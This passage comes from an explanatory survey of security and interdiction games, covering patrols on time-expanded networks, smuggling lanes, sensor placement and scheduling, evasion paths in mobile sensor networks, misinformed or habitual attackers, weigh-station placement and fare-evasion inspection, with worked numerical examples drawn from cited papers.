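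In a zero-sum game, the defender loses nothing if the attacker learns the inspection odds. When the two sides value targets differently, announcing the odds can help the defender by steering the attacker towards a target that matters less to the defender. Lin and colleagues prove that a defender who publicly commits to the right odds never does worse than when both sides choose at the same time, provided that an attacker with equally good options picks the one that is best for the defender. Without that condition, a best plan may not exist. The defender can get ever closer to the ideal odds, but at the exact point where the attacker becomes indifferent, the attacker may choose the more harmful option.

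## What changes when patrols move or the attacker can change route on the way?

In the games so far, the defender could place a checkpoint anywhere on the map each morning, and it stayed there. A police car or a coastguard cutter has to travel from one post to the next, and in *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024) criticize models without this constraint for letting the defender teleport. To intercept the attacker, a moving patrol has to be at the same point on the route at the same time.

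### A copy of the map for every minute

Researchers add time to the model by making a copy of each place for every time step. A junction's minute-3 copy has arcs to the minute-4 copies of every place within a minute's travel, and to its own minute-4 copy for a player who waits. A patrol and an attacker's route are then both paths through this larger network, and they meet if they pass through the same copy.

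If the attacker knows the patrol's schedule, Dijkstra's algorithm still finds the least-detectable route on the enlarged network. In this network, the attacker can also wait or circle until the patrol moves on, because each return to a place uses a different copy of it.

The network stays small, with 21 × 87 = 1,827 copies of junctions for 87 junctions and 20 time steps. But if every junction has two ways on, the number of routes passes a million by the twentieth step.

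Suppose one patrol guards a river with a north and a south crossing, and catches anyone who crosses where it is standing. The patrol can switch crossings every minute. If it alternates on a fixed cycle that the attacker knows, it never catches anyone, because the attacker uses the unguarded crossing. If it picks a crossing at random each minute, it has a 50% chance of catching an attacker who crosses once. The table gives the patrol's chance of catching the attacker under four rules, and adds an attacker who sees the patrol and crosses a minute later.

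| Patrol's rule | Attacker knows the rule | Attacker also saw the patrol a minute ago |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates from a known start | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates from a secret random start | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks one crossing at random and stays | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks again at random every minute | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A patrol loses nothing from being watched only if it chooses its crossing again every minute and can switch quickly. If the trip between the crossings took two minutes, the enlarged network would have no arc from the north crossing at one minute to the south crossing at the next. An attacker who saw the patrol in the north could then cross safely in the south a minute later, however the patrol chose its crossings.

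*The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019) grew out of a real, predictable patrol. In the 1970s, New York put a uniformed policeman on every subway train, and for at least the first months each officer walked back and forth between the first car and the tenth. Anyone in the first car who saw the officer leave knew he would walk to the tenth before coming back.

A fixed tour can still be the best patrol if the attacker can't see the patrol. In Garrec (2018), *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games*, the attacker does not travel but picks a place and a time, and needs $m$ minutes there to succeed. If the patrol can tour the whole road network without repeating a road, its best plan is to follow that tour from a random starting point. When the tour takes $L$ minutes and $m$ is shorter than $L$, the patrol catches the attacker with probability $m/L$. No plan does better, because if the attacker picks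 a place at random, the patrol can cover at most $m/L$ of the roads in the $m$ minutes it has. Networks without such a tour are harder to analyze. For two places joined by three roads, each a minute long, and an attack that takes three minutes, Garrec shows that the patrol's chance of catching the attacker is between 0.87 and 0.92.

### Crossing a patrolled area

*Iterative Game-theoretic Route Selection for Hostile Area Transit and Patrolling* (Vaněk, Jakob and colleagues, 2011) models an attacker who must cross an area from an entry to an exit while a patrol moves around inside it. The patrol has limited endurance and must return to its base, so it chooses among all round trips from the base up to a certain length. Both sides move at the same speed and know the map. Neither knows where the other is until they meet, and the patrol does not know whether the attacker has entered yet. When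 they meet, the patrol intercepts the attacker with a probability that can vary by location.

On a street network representing northern Taipei, with an entry in the east, two exits in the west and the base in the middle, the patrol intercepts the attacker with probability 0.146 when both sides play optimally. This figure depends on interception probabilities that the researchers assigned, so it illustrates the method and is not an estimate for Taipei.

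In this "transit game", as in the checkpoint games, finding the best reply to the other side's odds is NP-hard. Vaněk and colleagues therefore add new options with a fast, approximate search and run the exact search only to check whether they can stop, so the final answer is still exact. On an irregular street map, this cut the time from 77 seconds to 19, while the double oracle method took 30. On a regular grid, it saved only one second out of seven, while double oracle took 91. The largest grids they solved were 12 places by 4, with about 25,000 possible patrols.

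### One fine or many

Černý and colleagues study a wide family of games in which both sides choose a path through a layered network. How hard these games are to solve depends on what happens to an attacker who meets the patrol more than once.

Replacing the fixed sensors with a patrol in Lin and colleagues' example of two left roads and two right roads shows why. The attacker must cross two rivers, one after the other, each with a north and a south bridge. Each morning the patrol picks north or south at random and stays on that side, reaching each river when the attacker does.

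| Attacker's bridges | Meetings if patrol is north | Meetings if patrol is south | Average meetings | Chance of no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| North, south | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| South, north | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| South, south | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the attacker pays a fine for each meeting, as a speeding driver might, the four routes are equally bad. Such payoffs are linear, meaning that the penalties add up. A planner can calculate the average fine from how often each side uses each arc, without knowing which arcs it combines into one route. Those frequencies behave like a flow through the network, and a linear program finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

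If the first meeting ends the journey, as when police arrest a drunk driver, only the two routes that stay on one side are worth taking. Černý and colleagues call these payoffs binary. The attacker's choice at the second river now depends on the choice at the first, so arc frequencies no longer contain enough information. Computing an equilibrium becomes NP-hard, and so does finding a best reply, even when the probability of each of the opponent's paths is known. For the same reason, a program that learns by playing against itself may be unable to represent the best strategy if it sees only its current position and not the path it took.

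Černý and colleagues solve the binary games with double oracle. Within six hours, it solved games of modest size that a linear program listing every path could not, because the best strategies used only a tiny share of the possible paths. On a map of Lower Manhattan with 87 junctions, limiting each search for a best reply to one second made double oracle up to about three times faster and hardly changed the number of paths it needed.

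Larger games were not always harder to solve. In a game set in Minnewaska State Park in New York, with poachers as the attackers, the running time fell at one point as the researchers allowed more time steps. The extra steps let the poachers reach a rich animal habitat, and they then went there almost every time, which made the solution simpler. A supply game on the roads around Bakhmut, with 721 junctions, was also manageable because the two sides start far apart and their early moves matter little.

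All these games assume that neither side learns anything about the other on the way.

### Patrols and smuggling lanes at sea

Ships' routes have few obvious junctions, and *To Catch an Intruder* (Atkinson, Kress and Szechtman, 2017) replaces the network with a short list of sea lanes. Its example is the pursuit of drug-smuggling vessels in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The smuggler and the patrol ship each pick a lane. Because both are moving, they are unlikely to meet if their paths merely cross, so the model allows interception only if they pick the same lane.

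Lane $i$ is worth $r_i$ to the smuggler, after travel costs. The patrol intercepts the smuggler with probability $c_i$ if both are in that lane. If the patrol chooses the lane with probability $q_i$, the smuggler can expect $r_i(1-c_iq_i)$ there. As with the hidden sensor in the example network, the patrol's best odds make all the lanes in use equally good for the smuggler. If every lane is worth 1, the chance of interception is

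$$\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/c_i}$$

which is Washburn and Wood's formula for separate routes. The new element is that lanes can differ in value, and the table shows what follows from that. In each case the four values add up to 10 and the four interception probabilities to 2.

| Value of lanes 1 to 4 | Chance of interception in the same lane | Smuggler's odds | Patrol's odds | Smuggler's expected reward |
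|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 2.19 |
| 2.5 each | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.48, 0.24, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.24, 0.16, 0.12 | 2.26 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 each | 0.43, 0.57, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.29, 0, 0 | 2.57 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3.20 |

In the third case, the patrol spends most of its time in the most valuable lane, and the smuggler mostly uses the second most valuable. Both ignore lanes 3 and 4, which even with no patrol are worth less than the smuggler's expected payoff of 2.57. In the last case, the patrol never leaves lane 1, but the smuggler uses it anyway because the expected payoff there, 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, is more than lane 2 offers unguarded.

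The patrol can also divide its hours among the lanes. If a smuggler gets through lane $i$ with probability $e^{-\gamma_i t_i}$ when the patrol spends $t_i$ hours there, the patrol should make $\gamma_i t_i$ the same in every lane. Suppose it has 30 hours to divide between a lane where $\gamma$ is 0.1 per hour and one where it is 0.05. It should spend 10 hours in the first and 20 in the second, again giving more time to the lane where detection is harder. The smuggler then gets through either lane with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

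Atkinson and colleagues assume that both sides know the values and the interception probabilities from past interceptions. Their model reduces all questions of timing to the single number $c_i$, which makes it easy to solve but leaves out the hardest part of a chase at sea.

### Rotating sensors

Like a patrol, a camera that sweeps from side to side watches different places at different times. In the alternating-turn game of *A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization*, a drone faces a mix of sweeping and omnidirectional sensors mounted on building walls. The drone has a top speed and a deadline, and can choose when to pass a camera as well as where. The defender can slide the sensors along the walls but can't change how they sweep.

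A search that makes small changes on each turn reaches only a local equilibrium, because the chance of detection has many separate peaks and valleys. It would never find a path around the other side of a building, even though that path might be much better for the drone.

In 500 simulated trials, the average probability of detection was 0.103 with the sensors in random positions and 0.419 after the optimisation. Random placement is a weak baseline because no security team would put up cameras at random, and the comparison does not show how much the method gains over spreading them out sensibly. The 0.419 is also the average just after the defender's turn. Just after the drone's turn, it was 0.361. The two figures would be equal at an exact equilibrium. Since the drone can see the sensors and respond, the lower figure is safer for a planner to use.

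The search converged in 484 of 500 trials (96.8 per cent). The researchers report that one trial cycled endlessly (they give this as 2 per cent, but it is 0.2) and do not explain the other 15 failures. They also built a model airfield with a small drone and three cameras. Moving the cameras to their optimised positions raised the probability of detection from 0.68 to 0.96, and optimising the drone's path as well lowered it only to 0.95. These probabilities were calculated from the formula, not from counts of actual detections.

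Fixed sweeps are predictable, so an attacker who knows the cycle can plan around it. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026) models a defender who chooses where to put cameras and then points them in random directions, redrawn each hour or day. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the current directions.

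Ten cameras with four directions each have $4^{10}$, or about a million, joint settings. Bhargav and colleagues avoid listing them all by scoring each setting by the attacker's total exposure, summed over the cameras. Given the probability of each attacker path, each camera can then choose its best direction independently, which leaves only 40 options to compare. After each round, the attacker's probabilities shift towards the paths with less exposure, and the average of the choices over many rounds approaches the equilibrium.

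This score turns the problem into a game of fines, in which exposures add up, but the defender's real aim is to detect the attacker at least once. Maximising exposure is equivalent to minimising the chance of escape for a single setting and a single path, but not for random settings. Suppose one corridor has an exposure of 1 every day, and another has an exposure of 2 on half the days and none on the rest. Both have an average exposure of 1, but the attacker escapes with probability 0.37 in the first and (1 + 0.14)/2, or 0.57, in the second. A defender who relies on average exposure may therefore overestimate how well a site is protected.

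Bhargav and colleagues choose the locations by adding cameras one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves the equilibrium score. They prove that the score has a weak form of diminishing returns, which gives this procedure a performance guarantee. The guarantee weakens as the score departs further from diminishing returns. If no single camera can cover every path, the procedure has no useful guarantee, because placing the first camera doesn't improve the score at any location.

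### Sensors that drift

Cheap sensors scattered over an area may be unable to measure their own positions. Vin de Silva and Robert Ghrist studied this case in 2006. In their model, a fixed ring of sensors surrounds an area, and others drift around inside it. Each sensor covers a disc, always detects an attacker within it, and can detect when its disc overlaps another. De Silva and Ghrist asked whether an attacker moving continuously, at any speed, could stay outside every disc for the whole period. Mathematicians call such a route an evasion path.

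If the sensors don't move, the overlaps between their sensing discs are enough to show whether there is a gap in coverage. The overlaps can be drawn as a diagram with a point for each sensor, a line between any two whose discs overlap, and a filled triangle wherever three discs have a point in common. The triangles are needed because three discs can overlap in pairs and still leave a hole in the middle. The area has a gap exactly when the diagram contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point across filled triangles.

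For moving sensors, de Silva and Ghrist stacked these drawings in order of time, like the layers of the enlarged network. They proved that no evasion path exists if the stack contains an unbroken sheet that is attached to the outer ring all the way round and separates the beginning of the period from the end, because an attacker would have to pass through it. If there is no such sheet, that doesn't prove that an evasion path exists, since the only way past the sensors may involve going back in time.

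*Evasion Paths in Mobile Sensor Networks* (Adams and Carlsson, 2013) gives an equally powerful test that a computer can run as the data arrive, without storing the whole history. It also proves that no test based on overlaps alone can give the right answer in every case, using two networks that have the same overlaps at every moment although only one has an evasion path.

In both networks, sensors start out covering the lower half of the area, so an attacker can only be in the upper half. The lower sensors then withdraw to the edge, leaving a line of sensors across the middle with open ground on both sides. In one network, the line bulges upwards, closes around a pocket of ground from the upper half, and then opens the pocket downwards, so an attacker who entered it in time comes out in the lower half. In the other network, the line bulges downwards, closes around a pocket of ground with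 no attacker in it, and then opens the pocket upwards, so no attacker reaches the lower half. When sensors finally cover the upper half, an attacker can survive in the first network but not in the second. The overlaps between sensors do not show which side of the line the pocket is on.

*Time-Varying Spaces and Mobile Sensor Networks* (Karkos and Adams, 2023) compares the two networks to different knots tied in the same loop of string. The covered regions are equivalent in themselves, but they are positioned differently in space and time.

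Slightly better sensors make it possible to determine whether an evasion path exists on flat ground. Adams and Carlsson prove that it is enough for each sensor to measure its distance to its overlapping neighbours and their clockwise order, as long as the covered region always stays in one piece. A computer can then track every gap in coverage, labelling it suspect if it might contain an attacker and clear if not. If a gap splits, both parts keep its label. If two gaps merge, the new gap is suspect if either old one was. A gap that closes can no longer contain an attacker, and a gap that opens in covered ground starts out clear. An evasion path exists exactly when some gap is still suspect at the end.

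Carlsson and Filippenko (2020), in *The space of sections of a smooth function*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for an evasion path to exist in any number of dimensions, but it also uses information about the boundary of the covered region. Adams and Carlsson had asked whether overlaps and clockwise order would be enough on flat ground, without the distances. The question was still open ten years later, when Karkos and Adams wrote.

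### Changing route on the way

An attacker may also change route on the way. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker can learn. In *Safe Navigation in Adversarial Environments*, Keidar and Agmon study several versions of an escape from a moving pursuer, which differ in what the escaping agent can learn.

If the sensors are fixed and visible, the attacker learns nothing new on the way. Every stretch of the best route is also the best way between its two ends, so an attacker who recalculates at A in the example network keeps to the same route.

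Reconsidering the route does not help either if the sensors are hidden and the attacker learns only that nobody has stopped the journey so far. The attacker can plan for this news before setting out, because any other news would have ended the journey. In the two-river example, an attacker who crosses the first river safely in the north can infer that the patrol is in the south and should cross the second river in the north too. An attacker who fixes the route in advance already chooses north for both crossings.

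Choosing the route on the way helps the attacker only if they see something they couldn't have known in advance, such as whether a patrol is on the bridge ahead. An attacker who can see the first pair of bridges before choosing takes the unguarded one, stays on that side and always escapes, rather than escaping half the time.

This gain is limited because nothing an attacker sees on the way can be more useful than seeing every sensor from the start. If the defender knows how much the attacker can see and chooses the best odds for that case, the escape probability lies between its values for hidden and for visible sensors. In the example network, those values are 0.593 and 0.76 with one sensor. With five sensors they are equal, so changing route doesn't help the attacker. If the defender wrongly assumes that the attacker sees nothing, the escape probability can rise above this range, as in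 the earlier one-sensor case, where it was 0.783.

There is another limit on any network: if the defender chooses at random among $n$ placements, information gathered on the way can multiply the attacker's chance of escape by at most $n$. This is because an attacker who sees nothing can guess a placement and take the best route against it, and with the best guess will escape at least $1/n$ as often as an attacker who sees everything. The two-river patrol reaches this limit, since it has two placements, north and south, and seeing the first bridges exactly doubles the attacker's chance.

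If the patrol instead picks a side independently at each river, it has four possible placements. An attacker who sees nothing then escapes one time in four, and one who can see only the first river's bridges escapes one time in two. An attacker who can see both bridges at each river before choosing always escapes, because the patrol can guard only one bridge at a time.

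## What if the attacker is misinformed, acts from habit, or also counts distance and cost?

Real attackers may differ from those described so far, who knew where the sensors were, or at least the true odds of each placement, and cared only about getting through undetected. A smuggler may not have heard about a new detector, or may think that a broken one works. Some people take their usual road without comparing routes. A haulier with an overloaded truck also has to pay for fuel and time, so a long detour may cost more than it saves.

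### Sensors the attacker does not know about

Morton, Pan and Saeger's 2007 paper on nuclear smuggling has a second model, in which the smuggler and the defender can hold different probabilities for the same arc. Let $\hat E(r,X)$ be the escape probability that the smuggler believes route $r$ to have when the sensors are at $X$. The smuggler takes the route $\hat r$ with the highest believed value, and the defender wants the true escape probability on that route to be as low as possible:

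$$\min_X \; E(\hat r, X), \qquad \text{where } \hat r \text{ maximises } \hat E(r, X)$$

An attacker who doesn't know about a sensor calculates $\hat E$ as if the sensor were not there. In the example network, if the unknown sensor is on the route through A, the attacker takes that route expecting to escape with probability 0.81, but the actual probability is 0.405.

| What the attacker knows about the one sensor | Route taken | Escape probability |
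|---|---|---|
| Its position | Through B | 0.76 |
| The odds of each position | Any of the three | 0.593 |
| Nothing | Through A | 0.405 |

The attacker would also get 0.405 by announcing a route and letting the defender place the sensor afterwards. Nehme gives a short proof that going second never hurts a player in a zero-sum game. Suppose the defender uses the best visible placement and the attacker uses the best announced route. The attacker then gets at most 0.76, the result of the best reply to that placement, and at least 0.405, the result when the defender replies best to that route. The attacker therefore cannot do better by going first than by going second.

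The defender's advantage ends when the attacker finds out about the sensor. Bogyrbayeva and Kwon (2020), in *Pessimistic Evasive Flow Capturing Problems*, cite studies from the 1990s showing that truck drivers quickly learn where weigh stations are and try to bypass them. A defender with two secret sensors therefore has to decide how much to rely on attackers not knowing about them. If both sensors are on the route through A, an unaware attacker escapes with probability 0.203, but an attacker who knows about them goes through B and escapes with probability 0.76. With one sensor on each detour, the unaware attacker escapes with probability 0.405 and the informed one with probability 0.60. Putting both sensors on A gives a lower average escape probability only if fewer than about 56 per cent of attackers know about them.

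The defender can also benefit when the attacker believes in a sensor that isn't there. If the attacker mistakes a dummy on the route through A for a working sensor, they go through B and escape with probability 0.76, as they would if the sensor were real. If the defender also hides a real sensor on the route through B, the attacker escapes with probability 0.38.

Nehme's dissertation covers the case in which the smuggler can see some detectors and knows only the odds of where the others are. It suggests this version for decoys and upgrades to existing detectors. On the example network, the attacker escapes with probability 0.60 if both sensors are visible and 0.474 if both are hidden. If one sensor is visible on the route through A and the other is hidden, placed on the route through B 68 per cent of the time and on the direct road otherwise, the probability is 0.503. Hiding one sensor therefore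 gives the defender about three quarters of the gain from hiding both.

Hiding detectors can also make the defender's calculation easier. The border problem with visible detectors is NP-complete, but Nehme proves that the defender can solve the hidden version quickly for a single country if all detectors cost the same. Each smuggler crosses only one checkpoint, so only the share of days on which each checkpoint has a detector matters. Assigning half a detector to a checkpoint gave the solver misleading results in the visible game, but now it means that a detector is there half the time. With one perfect detector and three checkpoints that have escape probabilities of 0.81, 0.76 and 0.60, the best shares are about 41, 38 and 21 per cent. The smuggler then escapes with probability 0.47, compared with 0.76 if the detector is visible.

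### When the attacker is indifferent

In the basic model, it doesn't matter how the attacker chooses between equally good routes, because those routes have the same escape probability for both sides. If the two sides assign different probabilities, routes that look the same to the attacker may be very different for the defender.

Suppose the attacker believes that both detours on the example network give an escape probability of about 0.8, and does not know that the defender has two secret sensors. Software that solves for the placement and the route together can break this tie in the defender's favor. It puts both sensors on the route through B, assumes the attacker goes that way, and reports an escape probability of 0.19. But the attacker could just as easily go through A and escape with probability 0.81, the same as with no sensors.

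This is the usual, optimistic formulation. The pessimistic formulation evaluates each placement by the tied route that is worst for the defender. Its solution puts one sensor on each detour, so the attacker escapes with probability at most 0.405. It is harder to compute because it has three levels: the defender chooses a placement, the attacker finds the routes that look best, and the model then selects the most harmful of them.

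Bogyrbayeva and Kwon point out that exact ties are rare on real road maps, where distances are seldom round numbers. Two routes that differ by half a kilometre are much more common, and a driver may not care about the difference. Their model, described below for overloaded trucks, therefore extends the pessimistic approach to routes that are nearly as good as the best.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

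*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge on the same networks. The attacker has already broken into a computer system and moves through it towards a valuable target. The defender returns at random times to clean up. On average, the defender returns once per unit of time and the attacker makes two moves. The chance of completing $n$ moves before the defender returns is then $(2/3)^n$, or 0.44 for two moves and 0.13 for five, so the attacker has a reason to prefer short routes even where nobody is watching.

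The defender protects a fixed set of places, and any attacker who enters one of them is certain to be detected. The attacker plans each move by working backwards from the target, using one of three kinds of information:

- the exact set of protected places;
- no information, so that every possible set seems equally likely;
- a rough belief about which places have protection, which the defender may have shaped through deliberate leaks.

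An attacker with no information is easy to predict. On the example network, an attacker who thinks one sensor is equally likely to be on any of the five arcs rates the route through A at 0.648, the route through B at 0.608 and the direct road at 0.54. The attacker goes through A, so the defender can put the sensor there.

Whether the attacker's knowledge changes the defender's best plan depends on the network. In Kouam and Rass's model of a mobile industrial robot, with 16 places and 24 links, many entry points have only one route to a given target. All three kinds of attacker have to use the same few places, so the best plan is the same for each. A web application with 33 places and 57 links has four largely separate lines of attack, and the best plans differ. With five protected places, the attacker reaches a target in the web application about 9 per cent of the time under the best plan,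 and 27.5 per cent of the time if the defender guards only the shortest routes. For the robot, the figures are 2.5 and 16.7 per cent.

Kouam and Rass also prove that a defender never does worse by planning for a distribution of attacker beliefs than by planning for a fully informed attacker, provided the attacker's beliefs follow that distribution. In their example, the defender has one sensor, and the attacker has a 0.8 chance of success on each of two short routes and 0.35 on a long one. If a leak convinces the attacker that one short route is slightly more likely to have the sensor, the attacker takes the other, where the defender can place the sensor and catch every attempt. (Their text has the attacker take the route that seems better guarded, which must be a slip, but swapping the two routes repairs the example.) An attacker who sees through the leak takes the unguarded short route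 and again has a 0.8 chance of success.

### Defenders who learn by watching

Sometimes it is the defender who lacks information. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) starts from a model by Borrero and colleagues in which an evader repeatedly makes the same trip. In each round, the defender can close a few arcs, but only those already on its map. The evader knows the whole network, sees the closures and takes the best open route. The defender watches, perhaps by drone, but cannot react in time. It then adds the arcs the evader used to its map.

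A simple rule for the defender is to close the arcs that would hurt the attacker most, judging by the map so far. Suppose the defender of the example network starts with a blank map and can close one arc per round. In the first round the defender has nothing to close, and the attacker goes through A. In the second, the defender closes an arc on that route, and the attacker goes through B. In the third, the defender knows both detours, but closing an arc on the route through A is still the best choice, so nothing changes after that. The defender never discovers the direct road, but knowing about it would help only a defender who could close two arcs.

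Borrero and colleagues proved that this rule always finds the best closures in a finite number of rounds, and that the defender can tell when it has. The proof assumes the evader takes the best open route every time. Ketkov and Prokopyev study an evader who thinks ahead and may accept a worse route now to keep the defender from learning about a better one. Finding the best sequence of routes is NP-hard even for two rounds if the defender may already know part of the network. For two rounds and a defender who starts with no knowledge of the network, they show that, under a mild assumption, the evader should either take the best open route both times or use two different routes that each share some arcs with the best one. On artificial networks, an evader using a method based on this result consistently did better than the short-sighted evader, even when the defender's observations contained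 errors.

### Attackers who keep to their habits

The unreactive evader ignores the sensors altogether. At each place, this attacker moves on according to fixed probabilities that depend only on the current place, which makes the route what mathematicians call a Markov chain. Johnson and Gutfraind give the chance of capture when sensors never miss. Let $\mathbf{a}$ list the probabilities of each starting place, let $\mathbf{M}$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each place to each other place, and let $\mathbf{r}$ contain a 1 for every arc with a sensor and a 0 for the rest. For a target $t$,

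$$\text{chance of capture} = 1 - \left(\mathbf{a}\,[\mathbf{I} - (\mathbf{M} - \mathbf{M}\odot\mathbf{r})]^{-1}\right)_t$$

Subtracting $\mathbf{M}\odot\mathbf{r}$ removes the moves that meet a sensor, leaving only those the attacker can make uncaught. The $n$-th power of the remaining matrix gives the probability that the attacker is at each place, still uncaught, after $n$ moves. The matrix inverse sums these probabilities over all $n$, so its entry for $t$ is the total probability of reaching $t$. The formula also covers an attacker who revisits places.

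Suppose that half the attackers on the example network always go through A, 30 per cent always go through B and 20 per cent always take the direct road. As before, a sensor halves the chance of getting through.

| Sensors | Newest sensor | Escape probability | Reduction | Reduction by the best plan if attackers react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.753 | | |
| 1 | route through A | 0.551 | 0.203 | 0.05 |
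| 2 | route through B | 0.437 | 0.114 | 0.16 |
| 3 | second on A | 0.335 | 0.101 | 0.195 |
| 4 | direct road | 0.275 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| 5 | second on B | 0.218 | 0.057 | 0.08 |

Each sensor now helps less than the one before it, so the 63 per cent guarantee for adding sensors one at a time holds. Johnson and Gutfraind show that no fast method can guarantee more unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. They also prove that finding the best placement is NP-hard even against a single evader of this kind, whereas the earlier proof needed two evaders.

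With three sensors, the best plan depends on whether attackers follow habit or react to the sensors. Against habitual attackers, the best plan puts two sensors on the route through A and one on the route through B, leaving the direct road open. If the attackers react after all, they take the direct road and escape with probability 0.60, compared with 0.405 if each route had a sensor. Putting one sensor on each route when attackers are habitual is a much smaller mistake, raising their escape probability from 0.335 to 0.377. That placement also keeps the escape probability at or below 0.405 whatever the attackers' habits, while the other plan requires the defender to know those habits.

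Whether the attacker reacts to sensors makes no difference if the sensors are perfect and the defender wants to catch everyone, because every route an attacker might use must then contain a sensor. For a single attacker, this is a minimum-cut problem, which is easy to solve, although making the best use of a limited budget against the same attacker is hard. For attackers with many different sets of possible routes, Johnson and Gutfraind give a method for finding a plan that costs at most a known multiple of the cheapest plan's cost. With ten such sets, the multiple is about 2.9.

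The defender may also want to limit the harm to innocent travellers. If these travellers keep to their routes, the defender can add a penalty for inconvenience to each sensor, because delays at separate checkpoints add up. This no longer works if checkpoints become roadblocks and innocent people can also change route. Suppose each traveller can cross a river by certain bridges, and the defender decides which bridges to close. An evader who can use bridges 1 and 2 gets across unless both are closed. Closing both still lets an innocent traveller cross if they can also use bridge 3, but it strands one who can use only bridge 1. Johnson and Gutfraind count each stranded innocent and each successful evader as a mistake, and give a fast method for keeping the total low. If no innocent traveller can use more than k bridges, the method makes at most k + 1 times the smallest possible number of mistakes,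 or four times when k is three.

### Trucks that will only go so far out of their way

Most drivers will take a detour to avoid a checkpoint, but only up to a certain length. *Exact Solution of the Evasive Flow Capturing Problem*, by Arslan, Jabali and Laporte, describes this with a deviation tolerance. A driver with a tolerance of 1.2 accepts any route up to 1.2 times as long as the shortest. With a tolerance of 1, the driver never leaves the shortest route. A very large tolerance gives the earlier case of an attacker who will use any route that avoids the sensors.

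Overloaded trucks damage roads, so governments install weigh-in-motion stations, which weigh trucks without stopping them. Models for placing these stations grew out of work on where to put cash machines and petrol stations so that as many people as possible pass them on the way to somewhere else. Early models assumed that truck drivers, like petrol customers, wouldn't change route to avoid a station. In 2015, Marković, Ryzhov and Schonfeld introduced a version in which they do. A driver takes the shortest route without a station, as long as its length is within the driver's tolerance. If every acceptable route has a station, the driver stops overloading. The government wants to minimise the cost of the stations plus the damage from overloaded trucks that avoid them.

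In the smuggling model, a badly placed sensor is at worst useless. A badly placed weigh station can make matters worse than having none, because the truck drives further while overloaded. Suppose that in the example network the direct road is 100 km long, the route through B 115 km and the route through A 140 km. Overloaded trucks do $2,000 of damage per kilometre each year, a station costs $50,000 a year, and the drivers' tolerance is 1.2. (Bogyrbayeva and Kwon put the yearly cost of a station at $30,000 to $70,000 per lane.)

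| Stations on | Overloaded trucks use | Damage | Cost of stations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No road | Direct road | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Direct road | Route through B | $230,000 | $50,000 | $280,000 |
| Direct road and B | No road | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| All three routes | No road | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The government should build two stations or none, and one station is the worst choice in the table. The third station is unnecessary because no driver will go 140 km to avoid a fine on a 100 km trip. If the true tolerance is 1.5, however, two stations send the trucks through A and the total rises to $380,000, whereas building all three would have cost $150,000. A planner who is unsure of the tolerance has more to lose by guessing too low than too high.

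Marković and colleagues' method lists every acceptable route in advance, which is almost impossible on networks of practical size, even for small tolerances. Arslan and colleagues avoid the list. Their method first drops every road that lies on no acceptable route. It then chooses stations and finds the shortest open route for each group of trucks. If that route $r$ is within the tolerance of group $f$, the method adds the condition

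$$1 - \sum_{a \in r} x_a \;\le\; u_f$$

where $x_a$ is 1 if arc $a$ has a station and $u_f$ is 1 if group $f$ gets through. Either the route has a station, or the government must count the damage. The process repeats until no truck has an open route that the conditions have missed. On real and randomly generated networks, it was at least a hundred times faster than the best published method.

The speed depends partly on assuming that damage rises in proportion to distance and that drivers take the shortest open route. The least harmful open route is then also the one drivers prefer, so software that minimises damage finds it automatically. Bogyrbayeva and Kwon note that this fails if the damage also depends on bridges or tunnels. The software's prediction is then too optimistic again, because it has drivers taking the least harmful open route, and this can happen even when no routes tie for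 shortest.

In their pessimistic model, a driver may take any open route within the tolerance, because of traffic, fuel or slopes that the government can't see, and the government plans for the most damaging one. This can be too pessimistic, so a second version includes only routes that are nearly as short as the shortest open one. If the open routes are 112, 115 and 120 km long and the margin is 5 per cent, the limit is 117.6 km, so the government considers only the first two. If the 115 km route crosses a weak bridge, the government has to allow for trucks using it.

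On real road networks, the pessimistic plans prevented up to 13.25 per cent more damage than the optimistic ones. If drivers always take the shortest open route, no plan does better than one made for that behaviour, so the pessimistic plans have an advantage only if drivers stray from that route.

### Riders who weigh the fine against the fare

Detection ends the smuggler's journey, but a bus passenger without a ticket pays a fine and travels on. In many cities passengers can board without showing a ticket, and inspectors check only a few of them. Correa, Harks and colleagues (2014), in *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks*, model an operator who decides how often to inspect each link of a network with a limited number of inspectors. A passenger can buy a ticket and take the fastest route, or travel without one on the route $r$ with the lowest expected cost:

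$$c(r) + (1-\pi(r))\,F$$

where $c(r)$ is the travel time converted into money, $\pi(r)$ is the chance of meeting no inspector and $F$ is the fine. The operator wants as much money as possible from tickets and fines together, so an evader who is fined often enough is as good as a customer.

Correa and colleagues value time at 13.2 cents per minute, a figure from Dutch Railways. Suppose the fine is €50, inspectors check 10 per cent of passengers on the direct line, and nobody checks a slower route that takes ten minutes longer. Evading costs €5 on average on the direct line but only €1.32 in lost time on the slow route, so the passenger will not pay more than €1.32 for a ticket. If the operator instead checks 6.3 per cent on the direct line and 3.7 per cent on the slow route, evading costs about €3.16 on either route, and the passenger will pay up to that for a ticket. This is the equalising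 rule from the hidden-sensor game, with the extra ten minutes counted as part of the slow route's cost.

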